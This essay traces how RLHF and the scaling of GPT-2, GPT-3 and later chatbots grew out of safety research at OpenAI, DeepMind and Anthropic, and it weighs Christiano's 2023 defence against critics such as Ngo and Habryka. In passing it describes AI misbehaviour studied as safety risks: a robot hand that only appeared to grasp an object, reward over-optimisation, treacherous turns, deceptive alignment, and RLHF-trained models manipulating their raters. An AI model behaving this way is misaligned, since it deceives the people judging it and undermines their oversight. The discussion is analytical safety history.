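The 2017 experiments that used human feedback to train a simulated robot to do backflips had an obvious value for safety, but Christiano, Leike, Amodei and their colleagues also made a practical case for the method. They opened their paper with the problem of getting learning systems to "interact usefully with real-world environments", and claimed to have reduced the amount of human oversight needed so far that the method was practical for the best systems of the day. The experiments led to no product at the time, because a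 simulated backflip had no commercial use.

Amodei wanted to try the method on something more realistic. According to Hao, language models looked promising, but GPT-1 was too weak. He told her in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He worked with Alec Radford, who had worked on GPT-1. Radford gathered a larger and more varied dataset, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained increasingly large models, ending with GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters.

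Anthropic's founders give the same account. In a conversation among them that the company published, Amodei says that putting RLHF on top of language models "was the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing ones weren't smart enough for it. Chris Olah adds that the scaling work took place within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, partly because the team thought good forecasts of AI progress would get people to take safety seriously. The founders have an obvious interest in remembering their motives as good, but Amodei gave Hao much the same reason about three years before ChatGPT came out. Irving told Mallaby more bluntly that the team had struggled to get language models to obey instructions and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger".

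Ngo objects that by this point the engineering no longer followed the theory behind it. In that theory, iterated amplification, Christiano starts from the idea that a system that only imitates people may be safe, and tries to combine many such systems into something more capable that is still safe. The OpenAI teams added RLHF because it worked better than imitation alone. But RLHF trains a model to score well with a judge, so it loses some of whatever safety imitation provided. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same work. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and neither made much progress.

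The summarisation project fits this description badly. Stiennon and colleagues also measured what happened when they optimised against the reward model for too long, and found that people eventually liked the summaries less. Yudkowsky was pleased with this, despite his pessimism about aligning neural networks. He later explained that the team had realised in advance that too much optimisation would make the method break down, and had then measured the effect, which he called "unprecedented back then". A developer who only wanted good summaries would also need to know when to stop, but would have less reason to keep going and document the failure. When a commenter on *What just happened?* brought up Yudkowsky's reaction, Ngo said it moved him a bit from thinking the work had gone wrong predictably towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet.

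According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would be misused, so it withheld the full model and its code and let a few news outlets try a demonstration. In the Anthropic conversation, one of the founders remembers generating fake news articles with GPT-2 and messaging Amodei that it worked and could have huge policy implications. Critics, many of them academics, thought the fears were overblown or insincere, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI eventually released a partial version and, months later, the full model.

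This caution applied to the misuse of one model and did not slow work on the next. GPT-2 also helped OpenAI fund its successor. Hao writes that Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI. OpenAI's robots and video games hadn't impressed him, because he wanted an AI that could read books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a small group of researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 that could do a little of this, and the demonstration won him over just enough for the billion-dollar deal to go ahead.

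Mallaby writes that "the aggressive scaling favored by Amodei, Irving, and Christiano" started a destabilising race. He seems to be wrong about Christiano. Christiano denies supporting the scaling of GPT-2 and, as Ngo understands it, opposed it inside OpenAI, while Irving was in favour. If so, Christiano shares responsibility for RLHF but not for the decision to build ever larger models on which to try it. Ngo still faults him for never criticising OpenAI publicly while he worked there, because people who respected his judgment took his silence as evidence in favour of the company's whole strategy.

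### Scaling up to GPT-3

If GPT-2 was dangerous, a larger model would probably be worse. Hao writes that Amodei accepted this and concluded that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. A company well ahead of its rivals could, in theory, use its lead to work on safety. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the most powerful chips then available for training, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train a single model. Until then, people had considered a model large-scale if it was trained on a few dozen chips. Many of his colleagues doubted that the plan would work, and some argued that growing the models gradually would be more measured and predictable, but Amodei insisted. The resulting model, GPT-3, had more than a hundred times as many parameters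 as GPT-2.

Amodei's allies had reasons that had little to do with safety. According to Hao, Sutskever wanted to test his hypothesis about scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. They might have pushed for something similar without Amodei, though Hao attributes the plan to use every chip to him. Amodei says on his website that he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-invented RLHF.

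The argument that RLHF needed stronger models was good when GPT-1 was the best model, but it got weaker after GPT-2. In one project, people preferred summaries from a model slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2 to summaries written by humans. The smallest InstructGPT model was the same size, and labellers preferred its answers to those of the full GPT-3. Researchers could evidently have learned a lot about human feedback without a model the size of GPT-3. In Amodei's defence, larger models did better in both projects, and nobody could have known in 2019 how small a model would be enough. Research on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors also needs capable systems. But these are reasons to train a somewhat stronger model when a study needs one, and Amodei planned to train the largest model that 10,000 chips allowed.

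OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, so the plan to hold the model back didn't last long. Hao describes the reaction at other companies. Researchers at Google were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with the Transformer, a network design Google had invented. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Researchers at Meta asked their bosses for similar resources, didn't get them, and put together their own. The big Chinese technology companies took up large language models as one project among many. GPT-3 mostly changed the minds of researchers, while executives at all these companies held back funding until ChatGPT showed that such models could sell.

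Hao concludes that everything OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable", and that the race to build enormous models could only have started there. Ngo thinks she goes too far. Computing power gets cheaper every year, so in his view somebody else would eventually have built large language models.

### The scaling-laws paper

In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3 came out, Kaplan, Amodei and their colleagues published the scaling-laws paper. They charted how prediction error falls with scale and worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more data. The safety reason for the work was the one Olah mentioned, that credible forecasts would make people take the risks of AI seriously. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to alert academic researchers to the possibility of AGI.

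It is hard to publish a forecast like this for the benefit of safety alone, because an investor can use the same curves that alert a government official to more powerful AI to see that a bigger model is worth paying for. Kaplan and Amodei, who were among those responsible for the forecast, later made a similar point with many colleagues at Anthropic. They wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that nobody could foresee which specific abilities a new model would have, but that they believed the predictable overall improvement and the useful capabilities that kept appearing were together driving the rapid development of such models.

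Ngo first used the paper as evidence against Amodei's character, calling him unwilling to hold back even work that so directly sped up AI. Commenters on *What just happened?* objected that OpenAI had reportedly withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo retracted the claim, admitting that he had only inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's position as team leader and senior author. He was still puzzled that a paper could be published against the wishes of the person leading the work, and he suspected that the source had been too charitable.

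The claim that Amodei was opposed is therefore hearsay. The delay, if it happened, may have been a sign of caution, but a company might also delay such a paper to protect its lead. The episode is weak evidence about Amodei either way, and Ngo was right to drop it.

### InstructGPT, WebGPT and ChatGPT

OpenAI already had customers for GPT-3 when Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, largely on prompts that users of the service had submitted. The team called GPT-3's failure to follow instructions misalignment, but a dissatisfied customer would have complained about the same failure. The project gave OpenAI a better product and a working procedure for making more like it.

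Ngo considers WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet before answering a question, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on it in 2021. He mostly worked on reinforcement learning and had pioneered the algorithm that OpenAI used for RLHF, but he was sympathetic to safety and had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei. Ngo, by then a colleague, remembers Schulman arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. This argument helped attract several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders.

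The argument as Ngo remembers it is poor, because a model that is better informed from browsing can still mislead people. The WebGPT team gave a better argument in its paper. The model had to collect references for its answers as it browsed, which made it easier for people to judge whether the answers were accurate. This addresses RLHF's dependence on judges who can be fooled.

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher at OpenAI, says he argued with everyone involved at the time that looking things up was obviously not a good way to make models honest. He worked on neither WebGPT nor ChatGPT. He studied Goodharting, in which a system optimises so hard for a measure that the measure stops tracking what people wanted. He no longer thinks this research helped much with alignment, but he is confident it didn't advance capabilities. Gao also remembers calling one of OpenAI's other arguments for moving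 quickly a terrible idea, and saying "i told you so" when it later emerged that the company was investing heavily in faster chip production. These are his own recollections and they flatter him, but they suggest that a person inside OpenAI could see the weakness of these arguments at the time, and that not all alignment researchers there accepted them.

Ngo understands that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher who was on the team around that time described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF training, and ChatGPT left out the browsing, which had been unreliable. OpenAI emphasised InstructGPT when it announced ChatGPT, calling the new model a sibling of InstructGPT trained with the same methods. The two accounts are compatible, but the evidence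 for WebGPT's role comes from Ngo and one unnamed researcher.

If that researcher is right, OpenAI kept the parts of WebGPT that made it a good chatbot and dropped the part with the best safety argument, the references that let people check an answer. Those references came from browsing, and the first ChatGPT couldn't browse. This doesn't mean the researchers who joined WebGPT for its safety benefits were insincere. They had no control over which parts of their work OpenAI would turn into a product, which is a general difficulty with doing safety research inside a company that sells the models.

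Ngo calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI. It brought many billions of dollars into the field, and ChatGPT grew faster than any product before it. Hao reports that Google's leaders declared a "code red" and merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, who had mostly stayed out of the trend, fully committed Meta to it.

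The evidence that safety concerns motivated ChatGPT is weaker than the evidence that they motivated the projects that led to it. OpenAI presented the launch as a step in gradually releasing safer and more useful systems, but companies usually say such things. Ngo doesn't remember how the team justified the launch in safety terms and assumes they thought somebody else would release a chatbot if they didn't. One of his readers asked whether the team had included people who cared a lot about alignment. Another replied that Leike had announced ChatGPT on Twitter, but the first reader looked for the post and couldn't find it.

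### DeepMind turns to language models

DeepMind had taken a different route. When Ngo arrived in 2018, Shane Legg had recently set up two teams that took AGI unusually seriously. One worked on safety. The other was the secretive AGI team, which some employees nicknamed the "danger team". It trained AIs to control virtual bodies and for a while was developing a huge game world called Gaia, where the team hoped agents would become intelligent the way animals had, by hunting and eating one another. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it.

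The few people at DeepMind who were thinking hard about AGI mostly believed that it would need some kind of body, so the company paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. Even its work on language took place in game-like settings. In 2019, Leike, Miljan Martic and Ngo worked on training virtual characters to follow spoken or written instructions, as part of research that used imitation and RLHF. Ngo did a little of the sort of work he now criticises, though he says he was very unproductive.

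Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a version of "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI. Hassabis thought language models would have limited value because they had no contact with the physical world. Irving answered that people do have that contact, and that their writing already contains much of what they have learned from it. He also knew that OpenAI had trained models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, though he couldn't say so explicitly. Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance at DeepMind", and that his message was that the company had better catch up.

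Hao gives more of the responsibility to GPT-3. In her account, DeepMind had Irving's memo for months before GPT-3 convinced the company to put more resources into language models. Both accounts can be true, and they involve many of the same people, since Irving had supported the scaling at OpenAI and Amodei led it. But they differ on how much Irving's move mattered. Mallaby's account suggests that DeepMind might have stayed out of the race for some time without him, while Hao's suggests that OpenAI's results would probably have drawn it in anyway.

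In 2020, Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, which ended up with 280 billion parameters. Others took over the scaling, and Irving went on to lead development of Sparrow, a chatbot fine-tuned with RLHF. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research. Raters judged whether its replies broke particular rules, such as one against threatening people. It could also support factual answers with evidence from a search engine. According to Ngo, Sparrow was also important for the later development of Gemini, Google's family of commercial models.

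Hassabis had expected Sparrow to fail, because just using reinforcement learning seemed too easy. He said afterwards that the raw models weren't very compelling to talk to, and that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". His testimony is useful because he ran the company, had initially doubted the method and had no stake in the dispute among alignment researchers over who had sped up AI. But it is only his impression, and he hadn't compared Sparrow with every other way of training a chatbot.

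People at DeepMind gave two safety reasons for this work. They said that good safety research needed larger language models, as Amodei had argued at OpenAI. Some of them also thought that language models were a safer path to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning in virtual worlds, so speeding them up was good. Ngo replies that language models turned out to be a crucial bottleneck for AI in general, so advancing them sped up the whole field. He also finds it suspicious that people who feared reinforcement learning pioneered RLHF, which is a form of it.

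This last objection is weaker than Ngo suggests. The drift penalty in RLHF keeps the model close to one that learned from human writing. An agent that learns to survive in a game world from scratch has no such constraint, so somebody could reasonably worry about that agent and still be comfortable with RLHF. The objection is stronger against anyone who liked language models because they only imitated human text, since RLHF makes that less true.

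Irving has since left DeepMind and joined the British government's AI safety institute. Explaining the move, he wrote that technical safety work in AI companies improves safety but also speeds up progress overall. He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks, and he still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but he had found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He concedes the factual part of Ngo's charge but keeps most of his original judgment that the work was worthwhile.

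### Anthropic's first assistant

Anthropic's founders had scaled up language models in order to apply RLHF to them, and at their new company they did both from the start. In their first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they tried to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. They tested simple methods, such as giving the model a long prompt with examples of good behaviour, and found that this prompting did little or no harm to the abilities of their larger models. They also found that training a model to rank answers by quality worked better than training it to imitate good answers.

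They explained why they considered this alignment research. They wrote that earlier work had mostly dealt with very specialised systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or stayed theoretical. They argued that researchers had an excuse for this when there were no highly capable, general-purpose AIs to study, but now that large language models had broad capabilities, it was "time to tackle alignment directly".

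Ngo thinks it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor this way. Following a discussion by the blogger nostalgebraist, he points out that the team created the assistant in order to have something to align, rather than improving the behavior of an existing one. He is right about that, but the description is less absurd than he suggests. Testing whether human feedback can make a general assistant honest requires an assistant, and in 2021 that meant building one. The problem is that Anthropic was a company with investors as well as a laboratory, so the assistant its researchers built for their experiments was also the prototype of its product.

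*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022) brought the research closer to that product. The team collected people's preferences between the model's replies, trained the model on them with RLHF and repeated the process with fresh feedback about once a week. This training improved larger models' results on nearly all the standard language tests, whereas InstructGPT had at first done worse on several. Developers could no longer use lost performance as an excuse for skipping alignment training, and those with no interest in alignment now had a good reason to adopt the method.

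"Harmless" mostly referred to more ordinary problems than catastrophe. Ngo notes that the paper's main examples concern gender bias, calling mentally ill people "crazy" and giving opinions on gay marriage, and he regards this as ideological control under the name of alignment. Whether or not he is right about the politics, these examples are far from the danger that brought most of these researchers into the field.

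Anthropic's founders did see a connection. Daniela Amodei had run trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of a company's service, at the payments company Stripe. After GPT-3, she suggested that OpenAI consider having such a team. In the Anthropic conversation, she calls this work an intermediate step between AI safety research and something much more practical, and a way to "build the muscles" for when the stakes are much higher. The practice may be useful, but if preparing for higher stakes is enough to make something safety work, almost any change that makes a chatbot more polite would count.

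Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, and said the following year that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Ngo gives the company credit for waiting until after ChatGPT, but also notes that all three companies developed systems like ChatGPT in 2022, and that people nominally motivated by alignment were deeply involved in each of them. If the OpenAI team believed that somebody else would release a chatbot anyway, the group most likely to do so was made up of researchers with the same worries, who may have been reasoning the same way.

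## Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF research and the replies to it

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. In it, he explained why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, said he still stood behind those reasons, and replied to arguments that the work had done more harm than good. He and Habryka then argued at length in the comments, and some of Christiano's most important claims appear only there.

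Christiano suspected that people disagreed with him about RLHF because they disagreed with him about alignment, so he began his defence with his general views, which he had held since 2015.

### What he believed before he started

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people, perhaps helped by other AI systems, rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train it to take the actions they rate highly. He favours this approach, and RLHF is its most basic version. The alternatives he has in mind include writing down what humans value as a formula, or formally defining a property such as corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

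Christiano never expected basic RLHF to be enough. People find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to stop obeying, which researchers call a treacherous turn. By then it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct it, and it is hard to tell during training how likely this is. He thought it very unclear whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI was powerful enough to transform society, including alignment research. Many proposed remedies also rely on learning from expensive human judgments, so he expected work on RLHF to carry over to them.

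Ngo accepts much of this. In *What just happened?*, he says events have vindicated Christiano's prediction that AI would improve gradually and his expectation of "prosaic AGI", which engineers build without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. But he objects that Christiano treated a deeper understanding of intelligence as useful mainly to people who wanted to build an AGI from scratch. Such understanding might also help align a neural network that others had built without it, which is what Ngo now hopes to get from agent foundations. If Ngo is right, Christiano's way of dividing up the problem left out an option the field had in 2017, though this doesn't count directly against RLHF.

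### Why RLHF came first

Christiano says that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. They expected it to fail for boring reasons, so the deeper problems didn't interest them. The more ambitious methods of amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling couldn't be tried yet either, because they also rely on expensive human feedback. He took up RLHF "to try to facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

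Christiano first considered using artificial feedback from a program, which would have been enough to show that a model could learn from a practical number of judgments. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. Christiano then hoped to have RLHF working on language models by the middle of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

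By Christiano's account, he took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and it polished the summarisation work until the method seemed "production-ready". Some of the team then started applying the method to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe eventually led that work as a separate team. The original team also began the next step in its safety research, studying simple tasks on which people needed an AI's help.

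His main argument for this order is that most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time. A researcher who says "we could do RLHF, but it wouldn't fix problem X" will persuade few people if nobody has tried RLHF or observed problem X. Building the system also shows which predicted failures occur, and Christiano thought the safety community was taking weak arguments about this too seriously. He also thought a lot of earlier alignment research addressed problems RLHF could already solve, and was only necessary if RLHF turned out to need an impossible amount of human feedback. Once people found out whether it did, they would know what to work on.

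Christiano also valued the practical experience gained from RLHF research. Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work, and Christiano thought this judgment had little to do with experience of getting things to work. Some of these plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters. He worried that a community that avoided any problem whose solution would make AI more useful, and perhaps avoided engineering altogether, would be poorly prepared to implement a good alignment method if somebody found one.

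Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, added a scientific reason for RLHF research when he replied to Ngo in 2026. He argued that researchers need RLHF as a baseline. If they skipped it and got good results from debate, they couldn't tell whether the debating helped or whether the model merely benefited from human judgments that RLHF would have used just as well. Ngo answered that he didn't want alignment researchers to spend their time asking whether an approach works, because the answer carries so little information. He would have liked them to study debate the way Darwin studied beetles, out of curiosity about something other people found mundane. But a researcher curious about what debate adds to human feedback would still have to compare the two.

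The technical part of Christiano's argument holds up without any data, because a system can't learn from a judge who has AI assistance unless it can learn from a judge at all. But this only establishes the order of the work. It doesn't show that alignment researchers had to start in 2017.

Christiano himself raised the objection to the work's impact that he found most compelling, which was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. Alignment researchers could therefore have waited for other people to develop RLHF, and meanwhile studied approaches that worked better on small models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. If RLHF was valuable because it let people start on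 the next thing, then several years of that head start produced less than he had planned. Ngo is harsher, writing that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came", because Anthropic handed more and more of the supervision to AI systems instead of designing principled ways for people to check them.

### The arguments that RLHF did harm

Most of the later dispute concerns the first objection that Christiano considered, which is that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable and so hastens the arrival of dangerous capabilities. He made three factual claims against it, though he stated the second only in the comments:

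1. RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time. He called it "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could do a lot to fix the obvious problems.
2. ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF. He expected a very similar effect from a version trained "via supervised learning on good dialogs".
3. Other people would have developed RLHF anyway. It was "definitely going to be done sooner or later", and as the method became more important it also became more certain that somebody would do it.

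Reasoning alone can't settle these claims, because they depend on how well the alternatives to RLHF worked and what other companies were about to do. The first could also be true without helping him much, because ChatGPT was free to use when it launched, and critics mostly blame it for the investment and competition it set off, which can come long before any revenue. Christiano discusses ChatGPT only in a footnote, which he added long after publishing the post, when he saw how differently people had understood him.

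He also argued that any such effect was likely to be small, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person working on the same problem at the same time adds less than the last. He acknowledged that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation. The critics think RLHF is such a case, so the general argument mostly affects how much evidence they need to show it.

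Christiano also thought it unwise in principle to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones, which might keep taxes low but is a poor way to reduce the harm they do. He thought RLHF doesn't add the capabilities that make AI dangerous and only affects the risk indirectly, by making AI more useful. The critics could accept this distinction and still object, since their complaint is about the indirect effect. Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang and lead to faster progress later.

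The next objection was that RLHF hides problems. It trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad, but some bad behaviour looks fine. A simple example is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Critics fear that RLHF removes the visible signs of misalignment without removing the cause, which would leave researchers with less to study and give companies what Christiano calls a "false sense of security".

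He answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF whenever they want to see the symptoms, and can also train a model on the judgments of a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He thought RLHF makes it easier to produce the failures most worth studying, in which a model misleads or overpowers the people judging it. The robot hand example also supports this, since human feedback produced the failure and researchers could then examine it.

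This is a good reply as far as research is concerned. The objection that RLHF makes companies complacent is about their behaviour, and Christiano answered it with a prediction. He expected companies to use RLHF as soon as they ran into a problem it could fix, and to reach for some other superficial fix if they didn't have it. He thought the objection was unreasonably optimistic about how often superficial problems force people to look for deep solutions. His view is plausible, but it is a guess about what companies would have done without a tool they all now have.

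Other critics said that RLHF is more dangerous than imitation, or than prompting a language model so that useful text becomes likely. Christiano thought this was probably false for equally useful models, though he was uncertain, expected the difference to be small and wanted experiments to settle it. A commenter argued that a model trained only to predict text stays close to the world it learned from, and that RLHF distorts it in ways nobody understands. Christiano replied that ordinary supervised fine-tuning produces almost all the same changes. He did agree, however, that a model trained with RLHF will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, by manipulating them if necessary. If RLHF carries special risks, he thought people were far more likely to avoid them by understanding them than by hoping nobody would ever think of using RLHF.

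The last objection goes deepest. If training AI on human judgments can never produce a safe superhuman system, then RLHF wasn't a first step towards anything, and working on it obscured that fact. Christiano conceded that this would be a powerful argument if its premise were true, mostly because the benefits he claimed wouldn't be real. But he thought that the case for the premise was weak in three places:

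- Almost all the arguments apply only to AI that has passed human level, and nobody knows how far past.
- Nobody knows how likely deceptive alignment is if developers take simple precautions. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only because that serves some other goal of its own. Christiano thought the existing arguments made this plausible but couldn't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.
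- It may be possible to improve RLHF in fundamental ways.

Experiments could shift opinion on the last two. The first is much harder to test in advance because it concerns systems more capable than any that existed then. Readers' views on it will largely determine whether they think the research was worth doing, as Christiano predicted when he began with his background views.

### His concession about future research

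Christiano did not think RLHF research was automatically good for the world, and he described the kinds he wanted. One aims to prevent failures that developers can't train against directly, because they are too rare or because even one would do too much harm. Another trains AI to answer correctly when people can't easily check the answers. He also wanted research on clear cases in which a model seems to have information it doesn't give its users, or has learned what they want but does something else.

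Finally, he wanted people to create small laboratory versions of the failures they fear most, such as a model that behaves well until it can overpower its overseer. One commenter compared this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Christiano answered that a weak model overpowering a weak overseer endangers nobody. He admitted that some other experiments carry real risks, such as fine-tuning a model to find out how close it is to a dangerous ability. He thought outside oversight of such experiments was reasonable, since researchers tend to underestimate the risks of their own work.

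Christiano expected the research on his list to keep making AI more useful in practice, so the same objections would apply to it, but he tentatively thought it was worth doing anyway. His standard requires an argument that the work addresses important failures, which is stricter than requiring only the label "alignment research". Researchers would still judge their own arguments, however, and Ngo thinks this is where the field went wrong.

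### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka was baffled by the claim that RLHF hardly mattered commercially. He thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had just set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, beyond the effect of GPT-3, and he attributed most of it to RLHF.

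He also rejected the idea that other people were bound to do the same work. He said that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (the gap was closer to two and a half years). He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He seems to have overlooked DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, but it would have been poor evidence against him because Irving led its development.

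Habryka recalled that in his earlier arguments about RLHF, its defenders had mainly denied that it removed an obstacle to selling language models. They could hardly have said that others would do the work anyway, because they were also saying that their own contribution made a difference. He remembered Christiano reasoning that if RLHF were so commercially valuable, people who cared only about capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering.

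Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF. He saw value in doing it early because researchers could start sooner on the next thing and steer people towards a clean, flexible method before they settled on something cruder. Another commenter suggested that if the work was inevitable, its net effect must have been zero. Christiano disagreed, saying that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. His position is consistent, but if alignment researchers get credit for bringing forward the next stage of safety research, they must also accept responsibility for bringing forward the products.

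He then disputed that RLHF explained ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained one recent version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, with supervised fine-tuning and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF, and he thought the difference between them was modest. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant for ordinary users, where earlier models had been tools for developers, and that anyone could easily try it. In his view, people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3 and were going to find out eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He said it was reasonable to think that OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT had been very destructive, but not to count it as causing $10 billion of investment that would not otherwise have happened.

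Habryka doubted that supervised training could have replaced RLHF. He thought good example dialogues would be much harder to produce, and that without RLHF developers would struggle to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the models behind them were far weaker. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, as an example of the result without RLHF, though he was relying on somebody else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

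Christiano also argued that the team behind ChatGPT, which he believed was John Schulman's, would have managed without him. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety. He guessed that Schulman would have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully to him that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this, saying "John wants to make useful stuff".

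Neither man cited anything Schulman had said. But Habryka was right that Schulman is a poor test, since he had co-written a paper on AI safety with Amodei and worked at the same company as Christiano. An RLHF project by people with no connection to this group, which Habryka asked for, would be better evidence.

The two made more progress on the money. Christiano complained that if one added up everything that people credit with driving AI investment, such as the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and the invention of the Transformer, the total would come to far more than the investment there was to explain. He asked Habryka how much he thought the world would invest in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought this could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off:

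0.5 × 0.5 × $200 billion = $50 billion, and 0.5 × 0.5 × $500 billion = $125 billion.

So $10 billion was 8% to 20% of the part that depended on products, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product up to then. He had claimed that at least half of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, so RLHF's share would be at least $5 billion.

Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. If the claim was that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2% to 5%, he was probably happy to agree. He also volunteered a correction in Habryka's favour. Variances add up to 100%, but the sizes of effects don't. If total investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because

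100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)².

Another commenter gave a different reason why credit can add up to more than the total. If two people start a company and neither would have done it alone, each is responsible for the whole company by the usual counterfactual test. This weakens Christiano's complaint about the total, though he could still argue that many of the causes would have had substitutes.

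Finally, Christiano and Habryka estimated how much sooner the extra money would bring AGI. Christiano guessed that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. Apart from timing, he worried that more companies were now competing, and he considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the existing AGI labs. When an estimate came out that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

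These numbers are all estimates. One commenter thought Habryka's figures for total investment were far too high and suggested something like $50 billion for the major companies combined. Still, the exchange narrowed the disagreement considerably. At their closest, the two estimates differ by a factor of two, and both are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the part due to RLHF would be smaller. Someone who thinks AGI is likely to kill everyone could reasonably regard the loss of even four weeks as serious. Christiano and Habryka disagreed more about what had been gained in return for those weeks.

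In the footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He estimated that his work had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over the period, and had perhaps shortened the time until powerful AI by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He said that this was a big acceleration in some sense and that it would be wrong to dismiss it. But he didn't think it was a major harm for the world to wake up to AI a week sooner, because in 2018 so little work to reduce the danger was being done in any given week.

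Christiano made a more damaging concession in the comments, where he said he thought the strongest argument that people like him had done harm was that they had helped to train language models. He did not think RLHF was the main problem. This concession weakens part of Amodei and Irving's justification for scaling up GPT-2.

### Later judgments

Yudkowsky clarified that his praise for the summarisation paper was only for the work on over-optimisation. That praise doesn't necessarily support Christiano's defence, because someone can admire that experiment and still think that making RLHF ready for production was a mistake.

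In *What just happened?*, Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective, which almost none of the field's other influential figures have done. But he finds the arguments "very defensive" and would have preferred a neutral account of what Christiano got right and wrong. He thinks Habryka made the stronger case in the exchange about ChatGPT, and cites Sydney and the InstructGPT results as evidence against the claim that supervised training would have done as well.

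Marks read the same post and thought Christiano's arguments "mostly look solid in retrospect", except for those about overhang, which he called bad or half-baked. He agreed that RLHF was the right thing to do before other kinds of scalable oversight, and he thinks language models have turned out to be a safer kind of AI than the likely alternatives. He acknowledged that his job gives him a stake in the answer. He said that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he ought to change course if those choices had made things worse. He asked Ngo for a more careful analysis of the benefits, which he thought Ngo had assumed were close to zero.

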